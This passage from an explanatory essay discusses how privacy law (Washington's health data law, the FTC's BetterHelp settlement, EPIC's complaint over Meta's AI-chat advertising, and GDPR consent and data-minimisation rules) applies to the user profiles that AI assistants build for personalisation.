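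Washington's law likewise covers health information that a company derives from other data, for example with machine learning. A prediction that someone is depressed would count even if they had never mentioned their health. Individuals can sue under this law, which gives companies more reason to comply than if only a regulator could enforce it.

The case of BetterHelp, an online counselling service, shows how federal enforcement works. New users answered an intake questionnaire about matters such as depression, medication and previous therapy, and the company promised to keep this information private. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it then shared users' email addresses and information from the questionnaire with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. It also told Facebook which users had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's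 advertisements to similar people.

BetterHelp settled with the FTC in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $7.8 million for refunds, and the FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising. The FTC objected that BetterHelp had broken its promises to users and had disclosed health information without their express consent. A company can avoid the first problem by describing its advertising plans in its terms of service, but users who never read the terms may be little better off.

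A similar dispute concerns Meta's use of AI chats for advertising. EPIC, an American privacy group, has asked the FTC to suspend it. EPIC argues that an existing FTC order, which forbids Meta from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information, requires a formal assessment of the new use. It also notes that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but didn't announce the advertising plan until October 2025. People who confided in the chatbot in those two years could not have taken the plan into account.

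### What valid consent would need

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An email announcing a new use of old conversations doesn't meet this standard, because the user has not agreed to anything. A single "I agree" button for the whole profile doesn't meet it either, since someone might be happy to take a questionnaire but not to have a model infer their traits. A service could instead ask for four separate permissions.

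| Permission | What the person would agree to | What refusing would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Answer these questions about personality or mood | No questionnaire |
| Infer | Let a model draw these kinds of conclusions from my chats | The service uses only what I tell it |
| Store | Keep this information until a stated date | The service deletes it after the conversation |
| Use | Let it affect these features, such as the tone of replies | The feature works without it |

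Permission to use the data should also be specific to a purpose. A user who lets a system use their data to adopt a gentler tone has not agreed to its use for advertising, and any later purpose would need a new request.

Services should delete mood data quickly. In the SemEval data, once a person's usual mood was known, a morning rating did little to improve a prediction for that evening, so a service could delete the rating the same day. An average over several months is more useful for prediction, but it is also a better indicator of depression, so a service would need separate, explicit permission to keep it.

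Users can exercise their rights to see and correct a profile only if they can understand it. Monteiro and colleagues' tool linked each inference to the messages behind it, so people could see where a mistake came from. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about them. For another, the system treated a single request as a habit. Some people wanted to correct such errors. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it, so a service needs to offer both options.

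Some personalisation methods make these rights hard to provide. P-DPO represents each user as a set of numbers that people can't interpret, so a user would learn almost nothing from a copy. Deleting the numbers is easy, but the user's ratings have also helped to train the parts of the model that all users share. For a written profile, deletion should cover the source messages, the summaries made from them and any inferences drawn from those summaries. Otherwise the system could infer the deleted information again from what remains.

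Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without losing the service. Serving people who refuse is technically easy, since P-DPO already handles users it has no information about, and pooled training did nearly as well as personalisation in PRISM-X. A company would therefore struggle to argue that it can't serve people who have no profile. A user also can't consent on behalf of other people, so a company whose assistant keeps notes on a user's friends needs a different legal basis for those notes.

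Research comes closer to this standard than most consumer products do. Hu and Collier had approval from their university's ethics board and obtained informed consent from each iNews participant before the study began. Participants knew they were answering questions for research and received £8.58. The researchers used Prolific identifiers only to link the two parts of the study, replaced them with new ones in the public version, and paraphrased quotations from participants' written answers. An assistant collects information for years while its users are focused on other things, and the company may later change how it uses that information.

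Research participants who withdraw consent can't reliably have their answers removed from a public dataset once other people have downloaded it. Giving participants new identifiers doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because few people share the same combination of age, politics, region, news habits and personality scores.

### Whether a full profile is necessary

Data minimisation requires a company to justify the data it collects by what the data is for, which makes the prediction experiments legally relevant. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, hundreds of survey answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic ones. A company that collects data to predict such outcomes would therefore find it hard to show that it needed 279 personality questions.

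Supporters of personalisation can reply that many users want it. Kirk and colleagues list user autonomy among its benefits. Several participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study said they would use a tool that showed them such inferences, and one compared it to a journal. Another had decided that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy. Refusing to let adults make that choice would be paternalistic, especially when the standard model serves them badly.

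This is a good argument for offering a profile, but a weaker one for collecting everything. Under the GDPR, data minimisation applies even when the user has consented, so a provider may still collect only the data it needs. Users also have limits of their own. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 17 of the 18 participants described at least one accurate inference that went too far. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

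Whether it is justified to ask for a piece of personal information often depends on the purpose. If someone asks for coaching based on their personality, the model needs their trait scores. If they ask for recipes, it needs their allergies and tastes. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews improved predictions of people's answers to a social survey, so a detailed profile can be justified for some purposes but not others. "Improving your experience" is too vague to justify any particular question, because almost any fact about a person might improve something.

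Companies can test whether part of a profile is necessary as researchers test predictions, by removing it and checking whether the results get worse for real users. If replies are as good without the personality scores, the company should stop collecting them. Companies should need the strongest justification for using mood histories and inferences about mental health, which reveal the most about a user. Stated preferences and relevant past choices are a better starting point, partly because users usually know they have provided them.
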